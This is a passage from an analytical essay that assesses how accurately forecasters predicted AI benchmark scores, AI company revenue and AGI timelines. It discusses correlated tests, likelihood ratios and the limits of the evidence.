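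| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

The median forecast was close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Participants also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result 80% of the time. Across the five tests, the intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average.

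A few dozen participants explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some had expected the test to be hard and had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, those whose forecasts were too high pointed out that companies were training their models for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly to the maximum once they begin to rise. Nobody in Epoch AI's summary appeals to base rates from earlier decades of AI, which would be of little use for forecasting next year's scores.

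A single new result made forecasts of the best FrontierMath score much more accurate. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Predictions made before the announcement were around 30% below the eventual result, and those made after it were around 10% above, so participants overreacted slightly. Epoch AI's reviewer overreacted more, and in May 2025 expected a score clearly above 50%.

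The same people were much worse at predicting revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained it. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even with the correct $6.4 billion, assuming that revenue would double or triple, as many did, would have led to a forecast of at most $19 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. They also overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

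A more aggressive revenue forecast also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, found AI revenue well behind the essay's rough projection of about $100 billion a year. The highest count in March 2026 was about $60 billion, but by October revenue had reached about $100 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' figures.

Participants' accuracy in short-run forecasting was not clearly related to when they expected AGI. Epoch AI divided them into those who expected machines to surpass people at every job by 2030 and those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts for the five tests were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people expect AGI late because they expect test scores to rise slowly, while others expect scores to rise quickly but consider them weak evidence of progress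 towards AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its benchmark forecasts were too low. Members who expected AGI late because they expected slow progress on those benchmarks should move their date earlier. The error gives little reason to do so if they doubt that the benchmarks matter for AGI.

### How much these results can tell us

Four of the forecasts can be compared by dividing the actual growth rate by the predicted one, both measured in logarithms. The figures for *AI 2027* come from the forecasters' own grading of their predictions.

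| Forecast | Evidence it relied on most | Actual pace divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra 2020, effective compute | Image models of 2012–2019, adjusted downwards | 1.9 |
| *AI 2027*, a range of measures | Recent trends, with acceleration | 0.65, later 0.7–0.9 |
| Cotra, January 2026, time horizon | Trend since 2019 | 1.9 |
| Cotra, February 2026, time horizon | Newest models | at most 0.9 |

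The forecasts that relied on older data were too slow by almost half, and those that relied on recent data were too fast by a smaller factor. The exception was the S-curve, which relied on recent data but was much too slow. Overall, the results favour using recent data, but only weakly, because they all come from a period in which progress sped up. Forecasters who average in older data do badly in such periods, as economists did with American productivity after 1995. If progress had slowed, the ranking of the methods would have been reversed.

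The four rows also contain very few independent tests. Cotra made three of the forecasts, the last two concern the same series in the same year, and *AI 2027* was graded partly on that series too. The survey has a similar weakness because its 421 participants predicted the same five scores, which Epoch AI notes tend to rise together. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the five count as 1.7 independent results, however many people participate.

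Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. In the August update, Kokotajlo finds it striking that extrapolating time horizons, revenue and the speed-up in programming gave him "basically the same answer, independently". But he chose the inputs for all three, and a note to the update concedes that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Another good year of AI progress should barely change a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 and gives the current trend a 90% chance of lasting another year, while another expects AGI around 2050 and gives the trend an 80% chance. If the trend lasts, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in favour of the earlier date, and someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the earlier one a 53% chance of being right.

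A larger revision needs evidence whose probability differs more between the views. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raised the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, after models did much better than expected on large software projects. This implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. That ratio is reasonable if the models' success was much less likely with automation still far off, but the forecaster calls the new forecast "pretty reflectively unstable".
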